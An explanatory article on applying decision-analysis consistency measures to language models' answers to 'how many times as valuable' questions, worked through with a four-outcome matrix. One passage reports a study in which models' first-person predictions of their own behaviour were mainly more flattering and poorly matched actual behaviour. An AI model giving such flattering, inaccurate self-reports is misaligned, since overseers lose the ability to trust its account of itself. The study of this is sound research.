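# Testing whether a language model's values form a coherent scale, using pairwise ratio comparisons

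## Ratio comparisons and what they ask of a language model

A pairwise ratio comparison is a question of the form "how many times more valuable is A than B?", where A and B are outcomes, goods or options. Answering it for every pair in a set produces a table with more ratios than are needed to define a single scale of value. If the answers all come from one scale, they must be consistent with each other, so the ratio of A to B multiplied by the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C. Decision analysts have worked with such tables since the 1970s. Their best-known method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), grew out of Thomas Saaty's *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977) and helps people weigh options against several criteria.

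Researchers can ask a language model the same questions. Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to act as an assistant. People already let these models settle trade-offs for them, for example in negotiation, lending and advice on household saving (Buchanan and Foster, 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*). A model's answers about worth may come from something like a scale, or each answer may depend only on how the question is worded. A table of ratios can help distinguish these two possibilities. The evidence so far is indirect, because most work that combines AHP with language models weights the criteria for a practical decision. No published study appears to have computed the inconsistency of such a table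 for a model's own moral values.

### The matrix

This example uses four outcomes: preventing one death (A), one case of blindness (B), one broken leg (C) and one person's week of flu (D). The ratios below are invented.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: death | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| B: blindness | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| C: broken leg | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| D: week of flu | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |

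In a pairwise comparison matrix, the entry in row *i* and column *j*, written $a_{ij}$, is how many times as valuable *i* is as *j*. A careful prompt should also use "four times as valuable" rather than "four times more valuable", which some readers take to mean five times as valuable.

Only six of the sixteen entries are answers. The entries on the diagonal compare each outcome with itself, and the fractions below it follow from reciprocity, the requirement that $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$. If preventing a death is 4 times as valuable as preventing a case of blindness, then preventing the blindness is a quarter as valuable as preventing the death. Saaty entered the reciprocals automatically and did not count them as judgments. This halves the number of questions for a human respondent, but it assumes that the answers would be reciprocal, which a researcher may want to test. *Theoretical properties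 of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) notes that one can just as well ask how much less important the other item is. A researcher can put both versions to a model in separate conversations. Answers of 4 in one direction and 1/3 in the other would violate reciprocity, so this test needs only two outcomes.

### What the word "times" presupposes

A ratio comparison assumes that one value can be a multiple of another. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so its numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, also records the sizes of differences, but its zero is a convention. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50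 degrees Fahrenheit, a ratio of 1.36. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only its unit can change, and a length that is twice another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Many familiar ratings, unlike sums of money, don't support meaningful ratio comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which argues for collecting stronger data from the people who rate AI outputs, notes that a score of five out of five is not meaningfully five times as good as a score of one.

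A ratio scale of value therefore needs a zero, and every item on it has to lie above that zero. For the four outcomes, the zero can be the case in which nothing is prevented, so that each outcome is an improvement on a shared baseline. This is a modest requirement, since even on an interval scale the ratio of two *differences* doesn't change when the zero and unit do, as long as the baseline is the same in every comparison.

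Ratios are harder to apply to other sets of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a large study of language models' preferences, used outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, neither of which has an obvious zero. If a respondent thinks one is good and the other bad, the ratio between them is negative and can't be entered in a matrix of positive numbers. Saaty excluded items of zero weight for a similar reason. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes a web tool in which people judge "how much more valuable" one research document is than another. The tool assumes that all research does more good than harm.

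The same tool relies on a second assumption, that value grows in proportion to number. It interprets "50 times as valuable" as indifference between one item and 50 of the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits how a model's utility rises with quantity, and on such a curve preventing four cases of blindness adds less than four times the value of preventing one. The same respondent can then correctly give different answers to "How many cases of blindness would equal one death?" and "How many times as valuable is preventing a death?" A study should use one wording throughout.

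Narens (1981) pointed out that treating any variable as having a particular type of scale means making empirical assumptions about it. A language model will usually give a number when asked for one, but the number alone is not evidence that those assumptions hold.

### Consistency, and what logarithms do for it

In the example, A/B and B/C are both 4, so preventing a death (A) should be 16 times as valuable as preventing a broken leg (C). But the direct answer for A/C is 8.

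Consistency is the requirement that this never happens:

$$a_{ik} = a_{ij}\,a_{jk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k.$$

Two of the other three triples are consistent. The path from A to D through B gives 4 × 16 = 64, and the path from B to D through C gives 4 × 4 = 16, both of which match the direct answers. The path from A to D through C gives 8 × 4 = 32, but the direct answer is 64. This mismatch and the earlier one both involve A/C, and changing A/C from 8 to 16 makes the whole matrix consistent. A/C therefore seems the most likely mistake, though we can't tell from the arithmetic which answer a respondent would take back on reflection.

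Consistency matters because it is the exact condition for a single scale to exist. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, state that a matrix is consistent if and only if there are positive weights $w_i$ with $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$ for all $i$ and $j$. Ratios of weights are always consistent, since $(w_i/w_j)(w_j/w_k) = w_i/w_k$. Conversely, any column of a consistent matrix can serve as the weights. If we use the last column, then $w_i = a_{in}$ and $a_{ij} = a_{in}a_{nj} = a_{in}/a_{jn} = w_i/w_j$. In the repaired example the last column is 64, 16, 4, 1, and these weights reproduce every ratio. With the original 8 left in place, no set of weights can do so, and derived weights can only fit the answers approximately.

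A scale for *n* items needs only *n* − 1 ratios, while a full set of comparisons supplies *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With four outcomes, three answers are enough to fix the scale and the other three act as checks. With ten outcomes, there are 45 answers, 36 of which are checks. Comparing each item only with a fixed reference item takes less effort but leaves no checks, which is why the web tool uses pairs. In one of the tool's illustrations, a user's answers along a chain of comparisons multiply to about 5,000, while the user's direct comparison of the first and last items gives about 1,000.

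Logarithms make this easier to handle because they turn products into sums. Let $l_{ij} = \log a_{ij}$. Reciprocity becomes $l_{ji} = -l_{ij}$ and consistency becomes $l_{ik} = l_{ij} + l_{jk}$. In base 2, the six answers are 2 for A/B, 3 for A/C, 6 for A/D, 2 for B/C, 4 for B/D and 2 for C/D. These can be read as differences in height between four places. The climb from C to B is 2 and from B to A is 2, so the climb from C to A should be 4. The respondent put it at 3, so the triangle discrepancy is 1, which is a factor of two in the original ratio.

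Answers of 8 and 32 are equally far from 16 on the logarithmic scale, as they should be if errors are multiplicative, whereas on the raw scale the first is off by 8 and the second by 16. Stevens held that logarithms are appropriate only for ratio scales, so using them here also depends on the zero point.

The example shows two limits of the test. First, the ratios can conflict even when the ranking is clear. Every ratio above the diagonal exceeds 1, so death, blindness, broken leg and flu fall in a clean order despite the inconsistency. Second, consistent magnitudes can still be wrong. Halving every logarithm in the repaired matrix changes the weights from 64, 16, 4, 1 to 8, 4, 2, 1. The new matrix is just as consistent, but preventing a death is now worth eight weeks of flu instead of sixty-four. Saaty proved more generally that a consistent respondent may be giving some power of the underlying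 scale. He cited estimates of the exponent from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, that run from about 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shock. He expected an exponent of one when answers come from knowledge rather than the senses. It is unclear why that expectation should extend to a language model, which learns about magnitudes from how people write about them.

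### Where the method came from

Building a scale from comparisons is older than AHP. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), asked only which of two things was heavier, better or more excellent, and used the fact that people do not always give the same answer. Two items lie far apart on the scale if an observer picks the same one on nearly every trial, and at the same point if the choices split evenly. In the simplest form of the law the distance is $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$, where $x_{12}$ is the proportion of trials on which the first item was chosen, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. He applied the method to handwriting and lifted weights, and later to what *The Measurement of Value* describes as social values, including the relative seriousness of offences. The scale has an arbitrary origin, so it is an interval scale and cannot show how many times more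 serious one offence is than another.

Stevens and a colleague built a scale of loudness from listeners' judgments of the ratios between tones. A British scientific committee spent years arguing over whether such a scale counted as measurement. One member called any law relating the intensity of a sensation to its stimulus meaningless until someone could say what it meant to add two sensations. An analogous objection applies to value, and asking a language model for ratio comparisons does not answer it.

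Saaty brought ratio judgments into decision-making. His respondents said which of two items had more of some property and how strongly, and he converted their words into numbers: 1 for equal importance, 3 for weak, 5 for strong, 7 for demonstrated and 9 for absolute, with even numbers for judgments in between. He stopped at 9 partly because of psychological work suggesting that people can compare only seven things at once, give or take two. He also tried 25 other scales on problems with known answers, and the 1-to-9 scale did best overall. In one test, the respondent compared the distances of six cities from Philadelphia. The derived weights were 0.263 for Cairo and 0.397 for Tokyo, and their true shares of the total distance are 0.278 and 0.361.

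Two features of Saaty's scale matter for moral questions. A "5" in his table began as the phrase "strong importance", which doesn't obviously mean that one item is worth five of another. The scale also stops at 9, so it can't express a ratio of 16 or 64. Saaty handled widely spaced items by splitting them into clusters that share a member. Here, that would put death, blindness and broken leg in one group, and broken leg and flu in the next. Every ratio asked for would then be under 9, but nobody would ask for A/D or B/D directly, so the conflict between 32 and 64 would not show up. Open-ended ratios allow those direct comparisons, which can expose such a conflict, but they go beyond the range for which Saaty's consistency ratio, which compares a matrix with random ones, has its usual benchmarks.

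The judgments in the Philadelphia test could also be checked against measured distances, but no such measurement exists for the value of preventing blindness relative to preventing a death. Saaty warned that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good judgments, and with values there is much less other evidence to show whether the judgments are good.

### A model as respondent

*An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal subject for Thurstone's law as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. People get tired and remember their earlier answers, but a language model can answer each question thousands of times in conversations that share no memory. Asking for all six comparisons in both directions, a hundred times per direction, takes 1,200 short exchanges.

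It matters that the comparisons are made in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make new ones consistent by arithmetic. If it has rated A as 4 times B and B as 4 times C, it can multiply to get 16 for A and C. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a related case, in which ten models rated how monetary gains and losses would feel. The ratings followed a curve, but became nearly linear once the models could use comparative ratings as reference points. The study interprets this change as a switch from learned associations to local calculation.

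*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) treats each numerical answer as the sum of three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting scale, a persistent discrepancy, and random variation from call to call. Averaging over more calls shrinks the random variation but does not reduce the discrepancy. If a model's typical answer for A/C is 8 while its other answers imply 16, the conflict will remain even after ten thousand calls. Those calls are also not equivalent to answers from ten thousand separate sources, since they all go to the same model.

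At each step, a model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities. A researcher who can read these values directly can skip the sampling. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between investments by answering with a single letter. They read the scores directly where a model's internals were open, and estimated them from repeated choices where the model was closed. Commercial services often don't provide the probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on one marketplace (23%) returned them on request. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) names repeated sampling as the fallback, though it is less efficient than a single reading.

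A model that picks A over B 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, but it would be wrong to enter a 4 in the matrix, because the odds depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Halving the temperature changes the odds to 16 to 1 without changing the underlying scores. The scores are also an imperfect measure of worth. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model gave it.

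### Whose values the answers express

A person who says that preventing a death is worth 64 weeks of flu is normally giving their own valuation. A model's answer could be at least three things: its own valuation, its prediction of what a user would say, or a repetition of common opinion. The wording of the question partly determines which. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which state of the world they would prefer. Ford and colleagues gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay, so their test shows whether the model's predictions are coherent, but not whether they are accurate about the person.

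Even with careful wording, a model's own valuations could plausibly influence its forecast of a user's ratios. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities on a user's behalf. For GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the preferences those models had stated elsewhere.

The opposite error is also possible, where a model's first-person answer has little to do with that particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve model configurations predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Predictions from a description of the situation correlated with actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. First-person wording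 mainly made the reports more flattering. The study tested behaviour such as giving in to pushback, and ratios of moral value may differ, but the result is a reason to ask the same ratio questions about AI systems in general as a control.

A matrix of ratio comparisons describes a model under particular instructions and settings, and may not hold under others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries, and also tested whether the setting changes the exchange rates between outcomes.

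Here, "the model's values" therefore means only the valuations a particular model gives, in a stated context and over many separate conversations, when the prompt asks for its own judgment and describes no user. These valuations are close to what Buchanan and Foster call default preferences, which appear when the instructions leave a choice open. Betley and colleagues use "values" more strictly, only for preferences that reflect general principles. A valuation can meet the definition used here and still shift with irrelevant wording or have no bearing on what the model does.

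Common opinion is the hardest of the three to separate out, since a model may hold the majority's views as its own. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) deals with a similar problem by using situations on which people are divided, so that there is no clear majority to follow. By that standard, the order of the four outcomes is almost useless as evidence, because nearly everyone puts a death above a week of flu. The figure of 64 is better evidence, because far fewer people would agree on it.

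## How the consistency ratio works and what its cutoff means

Anyone can check the four-outcome matrix by hand and find the conflict over death and broken leg (A/C), where the direct answer is 8 and the indirect one is 16. Ten outcomes would give 120 triples to check, so decision analysts summarize the whole matrix with one number, most often Saaty's consistency ratio (CR). They usually accept a matrix if its CR is at most 0.1 and otherwise ask the respondent to reconsider. The four-outcome matrix has a CR of about 0.02, so it passes easily even though one answer is off by a factor of two.

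### From an eigenvalue to an index

In the repaired matrix, A/C is 16 and the weights are 64, 16, 4 and 1. Multiplying each entry in the first row by the weight of its column and adding the products gives 1 × 64 + 4 × 16 + 16 × 4 + 64 × 1 = 256, which is four times the first weight. The same calculation for every other row also gives four times that row's weight. A consistent matrix with *n* rows always gives *n* times each weight, because the entry in row *i* and column *j* is $w_i/w_j$, so each of the *n* products in row *i* equals $w_i$. A set of weights that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue.

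With the original 8 restored, the matrix multiplies the same weights by 3.5, 4, 5 and 4 instead of by a single number. Perron proved that every matrix of positive numbers has some set of positive weights that are all multiplied by the same number. Here those weights are about 54.5, 16, 4.8 and 1, and the multiplier is 4.06. The weights are the principal eigenvector, and the multiplier is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$.

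This eigenvalue can never fall below *n*, the number of items. Let $e_{ij} = a_{ij}w_j/w_i$ be the factor by which a stated ratio exceeds the ratio implied by the weights. The eigenvector condition makes these factors add up to $\lambda_{\max}$ in every row. Summing over all *n* rows gives

$$n\lambda_{\max} = n + \sum_{i<j}\left(e_{ij} + \frac{1}{e_{ij}}\right) \ge n + n(n-1) = n^2.$$

The inequality holds because a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and exactly 2 only when the number is 1. So the eigenvalue equals *n* only if every stated ratio matches the ratio of the two weights, which means the matrix is consistent.

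Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}.$$

In the example, the index is 0.061/3, or about 0.02. The index equals half the average of $e_{ij} + 1/e_{ij} - 2$ over all pairs, where $e_{ij}$ is the stated ratio divided by the fitted one. For small errors, that quantity is close to the square of the log residual, $\log e_{ij}$. Twice the index is therefore the variance of the errors, as Saaty showed. In the example, the variance is about 0.04 and the standard deviation about 0.2, so the stated ratios typically differ from the fitted ones by a factor of about $\exp(0.2)$, or 1.22.

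### The random index and the 0.1 cutoff

To decide whether a consistency index is large, Saaty compared it with the random index, which is the average index of many randomly filled matrices. A computer fills each place above the diagonal of these matrices with a value drawn at random from 1/9, 1/8, …, 1/2, 1, 2, …, 9 and enters the reciprocals below. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) gives a random index of 0.884 for four items, rising to 1.486 for ten. The consistency ratio (CR) is the consistency index divided by the random index, which for the example is 0.0202/0.884, or 0.023. A CR of 1 means that the answers are as inconsistent as random ones are on average.

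Saaty's original case for the cutoff was brief. He first offered a rough statistical test that accepts any index up to 2, but random matrices on his scale average less than 1.6, so the test would accept most of them. He then suggested comparing the index with the average for random matrices and asking for a ratio "of the order of 0.1". Obata and Shiraishi (2026) recount in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices in Analytic Hierarchy Process* that he had also applied 0.1 to the unscaled index, with no theoretical basis, before using it for the CR.

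Help pages for AHP software give a fuller rationale for the cutoff. Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio* credits Saaty with the idea that people should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, but need some inconsistency to learn. Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency* argues that, for a measurement between 1 and 10, a change of a whole unit is substantial and a change of one percent is negligible, so a tenth is the size of adjustment worth attending to. This argument gives a reason to pick a tenth over a hundredth, but it doesn't connect a CR of 0.1 to any particular error in the weights.

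Practitioners also tightened the cutoff for small matrices, but they differ on the limit for four items. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) reports Saaty's later limits as 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four, while Decision Lens recommends 0.05 and 0.09.

*Decision-Making with the AHP* (Saaty, 2001) gives two reasons to tolerate inconsistency, and only the second applies well to a language model. The first is that people who could not be inconsistent would be like robots, unable to change their minds on new evidence. A model that answers six questions in six separate conversations learns nothing between them, so any conflict among its ratios is not due to new evidence. The second reason is that judgments are approximate, and forcing them into exact agreement can distort them.

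The cutoff is also a poor guide to whether the derived weights are right. In one of Saaty's early tests, two groups judged the relative brightness of four identical objects at different distances from a light. The first group's eigenvalue was 4.39, which gives a CR of about 0.15 and fails the cutoff. The second group's was 4.1, which gives a CR of about 0.04 and passes. Yet the first group's weights were almost as accurate as the second's. The brightest object received a weight of 0.61 from the first group and 0.62 from the second, and the correct value under the inverse-square law is 0.61. The next object received 0.24 and 0.22, and its correct value is 0.22.

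### How large an error gets through

Suppose that all answers but one fit a single scale exactly, and the remaining answer is off by a factor *m*. The equation for the eigenvalue then reduces to

$$\lambda^2(\lambda - n) = (n-2)\left(m + \frac{1}{m} - 2\right).$$

For the four-outcome matrix, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so $\lambda^2(\lambda - 4) = 1$ and $\lambda$ is 4.06. The same equation shows how much inconsistency the cutoff allows as the matrix grows.

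| Items | Random index | CR if one answer is off by a factor of 2 | Largest single error that passes at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.051 | factor of 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.023 | factor of 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.009 | factor of 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.003 | factor of 23 |

With four outcomes, a respondent could value preventing a death at 4 times preventing blindness, and preventing blindness at 4 times preventing a broken leg, but value preventing a death at only 4 times preventing a broken leg, when the first two answers imply 16. If the other three answers stay as they were, the CR is 0.094 and the matrix passes at 0.1. With ten outcomes, one answer could be wrong by a factor of 20 and the matrix would still pass if the other 44 were consistent. Even a small cycle can pass, as a later section shows.

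So the same CR means different things for matrices of different sizes. Obata and Shiraishi propose a test for whether an index is comparable across sizes. Each item is removed in turn, and the average index of the resulting smaller matrices must equal the index of the full one. In the example, removing the flu or the blindness leaves a triple with a consistency index of 0.027, and removing either of the other outcomes leaves a consistent triple. The average is 0.013, well below the full matrix's 0.020. Dividing by the random index narrows the gap but doesn't close it, giving an average of 0.026 and a full-matrix value of 0.023. The index that Obata and Shiraishi arrive at passes the test. It is the average, over all triples, of $m + 1/m - 2$, where *m* is now the factor by which the direct and indirect ratios in a triple disagree.

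### What happens when the scale stops at 9

For three items the eigenvalue has a simple form. Call the factor by which the direct and indirect ratios disagree the mismatch factor, *m*. The principal eigenvector divides the mismatch equally among the three answers, so each is off by *d*, the cube root of *m*, and every row of error factors adds up to

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + d + \frac{1}{d}.$$

A respondent might value A at 9 times B and B at 9 times C. The true ratio of A to C is then 81, but Saaty's scale stops at 9, so the respondent answers 9 to all three comparisons. The mismatch factor is 81/9 = 9, *d* is 2.08, the eigenvalue is 3.56 and the consistency index is 0.28. The exact random index for three items is 0.5245, which makes the CR 0.53. Published tables give different random indices because of rounding or simulation. The CR is 0.54 with an index of 0.52, and 0.48 with the 0.58 in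 Obata and Shiraishi's table. All three CRs are far above the cutoff, only because the scale cannot record 81.

Calculating a missing answer instead of asking for it doesn't help if the calculated value is also capped at 9. Ágoston and Csató give a matrix with four answers (A/C = 9, B/C = 2, B/D = 8 and C/D = 4) and two blanks. The answers fit a single scale perfectly, which makes A/D 36. If the filled-in values can't exceed 9, the lowest possible eigenvalue is 4.186, which gives a CR of 0.20 using their random index for two missing answers.

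The gaps between whole numbers also cause inconsistency. If A is worth 3 times C and B is worth 2 times C, then A should be worth 1.5 times B, but 1.5 is not on the scale. Saaty's 17 values allow roughly 24 million four-item matrices, of which only 343 are consistent. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* describes this inconsistency as built in, and notes that an analyst has to separate it from the respondent's own inconsistency before deciding which answers to adjust.

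An open-ended question avoids both problems but leaves the CR without its denominator, the random index, because there is no natural choice of random distribution for a scale with no upper end. The random index depends heavily on the largest number allowed. In Saaty's simulations, which used only 50 matrices for each combination of size and scale, the four-item average was 0.34 for a scale ending at 5, 0.85 for one ending at 9 and 10.4 for one ending at 90. The four-outcome example includes a 64, so the 0.884 used above does not strictly apply to it. Dividing by 10.4 instead would give a CR of 0.002, and with a denominator that large, the 0.1 rule would accept almost anything a language model might write.

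### Error variance and the worst triangle

The geometric consistency index needs no random matrices. It fits weights to the logarithms of the ratios by least squares, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of each row, and then averages the squared log residuals. In the form that Brunelli and Fedrizzi give,

$$GCI = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i<j}\ln^2\left(a_{ij}\frac{w_j}{w_i}\right).$$

The divisor, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, is the number of answers that act as checks, so the index is an ordinary estimate of error variance. In the example, the fit leaves half of the logarithmic discrepancy on A/C and a quarter on each of the four other answers that involve A or C. The squared residuals add up to 0.24, and dividing by the three checks gives an index of 0.08. Its square root is 0.28, or a typical error factor of about 1.33. Saaty's index gave a factor of 1.22 because it averages over all six answers,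 although three of them were needed to set the scale.

A figure of 1.33 is easier to interpret than a CR of 0.02 because it has the same units as the answers. But it describes a typical error, so it may not match the error in any of the example's six answers, five of which could be exactly right.

*A New Definition of Consistency of Pairwise Comparisons* (Koczkodaj, 1993) instead scores a matrix by its least consistent triple. The index is $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the largest mismatch factor of any triple. It is 0 for a consistent matrix and approaches 1 as the largest mismatch grows. Computing it also identifies the least consistent triple. The usual cutoff is 1/3, which corresponds to a mismatch factor of 1.5. The four-outcome matrix fails because it scores 1/2.

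These methods all rank single triples in the same order of inconsistency. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) reports a proof that triples have only one natural inconsistency ranking, the ranking by mismatch factor, and that almost all indices follow it. The methods can differ once there are four items, when an index has to combine several triples. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) describes a trade-off between averages, which use every comparison but hide extremes, and a worst-case index, which is unaffected by any change outside the worst triple.

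Koczkodaj and his co-author Szwarc supported this objection with a matrix of ones in which a single answer is *x*. As the number of items grows, Saaty's index tends to zero however large *x* is, which they considered absurd. Brunelli (2016), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, replied with the example of a student who gets one terrible grade and then only excellent ones. Her average recovers, and few people would consider that absurd. He also noted that Koczkodaj's index stays at 1/2 when one answer is off by a factor of two, whether there are three items or three hundred.

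Brunelli's defence relies on an analogy with sampling, where more observations dilute a stray one. The analogy is reasonable for a person who answers each question once and may have slipped. It is much weaker for a language model if the figure for A/C is an average over hundreds of conversations, because a persistent discrepancy of the kind Ford and colleagues describe is not a slip. Diluting that discrepancy does little harm if the purpose is to derive usable weights, but it can hide the evidence a researcher needs to find out whether the model's values form a scale at all.

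Koczkodaj's index has the opposite weakness, because it reacts strongly to noise. Suppose a respondent has a scale, but each answer carries an independent, normally distributed error with a typical factor of 1.22. About a quarter of all triples will then have a mismatch above 1.5, and a matrix of ten items has 120 triples, so it will almost always contain at least one. The index makes sense for a model only after averaging has removed most of the noise.

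### What an index ought to do

With so many indices in circulation, several researchers have tried to say what any reasonable one must satisfy. Brunelli and Fedrizzi propose five axioms:

1. All consistent matrices receive the same value, and no inconsistent matrix receives it.
2. The order in which the items are listed makes no difference.
3. Raising every ratio to the same power above 1, which makes all the preferences stronger, cannot lower the index.
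4. Starting from a consistent matrix and pushing one answer further from its correct value cannot lower the index.
5. Small changes in the answers produce only small changes in the index.

In *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, Brunelli (2015) adds the condition that reversing every preference should leave the index unchanged, and shows that Koczkodaj's index meets all six conditions. Koczkodaj and Szwarc propose their own axioms, and justify one by saying that making a triple less consistent cannot make the whole matrix more consistent. Brunelli gives a counterexample: in a five-item matrix, raising one ratio from 7 to 7.5 worsens a triple whose indirect ratio is 6 but improves two others whose indirect ratios are 8. Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024) review these systems in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency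 Indices' Properties*. They describe the literature as fragmented and observe that many indices have no cutoff.

The third axiom matters for comparing models. Doubling every logarithm multiplies the geometric index by four, so a model that keeps all its ratios close to 1 will look more consistent than a model with the same pattern of disagreement spread over a wider range. Barzilai's relative error corrects for this by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the squared logarithms. In the example, that is 0.5/73 in base 2, so a single scale accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the answers. However, relative error breaks the fourth axiom, because it starts to fall again once an answer is wrong enough. In the repaired matrix, this would happen only if A/C were below 1/65,000, so the violation has little practical importance here.

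### Missing answers

Respondents sometimes skip comparisons. *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (Kułakowski and Talaga, 2019) lists lack of time and ethical or moral doubts among the reasons. A language model might likewise decline to compare a death with a week of flu (D).

The standard treatment fills the gaps with the values that make the eigenvalue as small as possible. These values are unique as long as a chain of answered comparisons connects every pair of items. If the model in the example refuses to compare A with D, the missing ratio is filled in as about 45, which lies between the 64 implied by going through blindness and the 32 implied by going through the broken leg. The consistency index then drops from 0.020 to 0.015.

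Part of that drop is artificial, since the method chose the missing answer to flatter the matrix. Ágoston and Csató therefore recomputed the random index for incomplete matrices, filling the gaps in the random ones by the same method, but within the limits of Saaty's scale. For four items it falls from 0.884 with no gaps to 0.583 with one and 0.306 with two. The example's CR is then 0.026, slightly worse than before the refusal. The unadjusted denominator would have given 0.017, and the model would have gained by refusing. Csató and Bozóki give an approximation for *k* gaps:

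$$RI_{n,k} \approx \left[1 - \frac{2k}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]RI_n.$$

The term in brackets is the share of checks that remain. We can adjust the geometric index in the same way by fitting only the existing answers and dividing by the number of remaining checks, which gives 0.09 here.

The positions of missing comparisons also affect the CR. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) gives the example of a four-item matrix in which three ratios along a chain multiply to 16, the direct comparison of the chain's two ends gives 5, and the other two comparisons are missing. The matrix passes with a CR of 0.093 when the random index depends only on the number of missing comparisons, but fails with a CR of 0.107 when the index also accounts for their positions. Such a small difference in the random index should not decide whether a respondent's values count as coherent.

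### A better standard of comparison for a model

The denominator of Saaty's ratio is the average inconsistency of a respondent who answers at random. A language model can easily be more consistent than that without having a scale of value, just by knowing the order of the outcomes. For example, a respondent who ranks three outcomes correctly but picks each ratio at random from 1 to 9 has an average CR of 0.39, which is about 60% less inconsistency than answering entirely at random.

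A respondent who gives the same ratio every time can get an even lower CR. Suppose someone knows the order of four outcomes and answers "twice as valuable" to all six comparisons, including death against flu. The eigenvalue is 4.12 and the CR is 0.046. With ten outcomes and 45 identical answers, the CR is 0.044. Neither matrix contains any information about magnitude, yet both pass even the stricter cutoffs. A model that habitually gives the same round number could pass in the same way, though a Koczkodaj index of 1/2 would reveal the inconsistency.

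Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, also objects to random matrices, because they look nothing like what a person with a purpose would write. He instead simulates purposeful matrices by drawing a set of weights, computing the exact ratios, and replacing each ratio with a random choice among the five nearest whole numbers on Saaty's scale. He then sorts 180,000 such matrices into consistent and inconsistent groups, according to how often a triple reverses a preference implied by the whole matrix and how severe the worst reversal is. A classifier using those features agrees with the grouping 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the CR. This comparison favors the classifier, because the same features defined the groups. Bose's objection to random matrices holds without this result, but his simulation still requires an assumption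 about how large a respondent's errors are.

With a language model, a researcher can measure those errors. The method would be to ask each comparison many times in separate conversations, average the logarithms of the answers for each pair, and compute the geometric index from the averages. If the averages come from a single scale, the only remaining source of misfit is random variation that the averaging did not remove. With *r* repeats and a variance of $s^2$ among single log answers, that variation is $s^2/r$, so the quantity to examine is

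$$F = \frac{GCI}{s^2/r}.$$

Statisticians use the same comparison to test whether a curve fits repeated measurements. Applying it to a model's moral ratios is an inference from that practice, and the AHP literature contains no ready-made version. A value near 1 means the misfit is no larger than the model's own variability would produce.

The example's matrix has a CR of 0.023 whether its entries are single answers or averages, but *F* depends on which they are. Suppose single answers vary by a typical factor of 1.35, so that *s* is 0.3. If the matrix came from one answer per question, *F* would be 0.08/0.09, or about 0.9, and noise alone could explain the conflict over A/C. If it came from averages over a hundred answers per question, *F* would be 89, and noise could not explain the conflict.

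With enough repeats, even a trivial discrepancy produces a large *F*, so the size of the discrepancy matters too. In this example, the square root of the geometric index is 0.28, which can be compared directly with the 0.3 for single answers. The misfit is real and about as large as the model's ordinary variation from one conversation to the next. Any misfit will also look enormous if the model is set to produce its most likely output every time, because it will then repeat itself almost exactly and *s* will be nearly zero. The repeats should therefore vary the wording and the order of presentation, so that *s* reflects how much the answer changes when nothing relevant to worth has changed.

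## Consistency ratios of matrices written by language models

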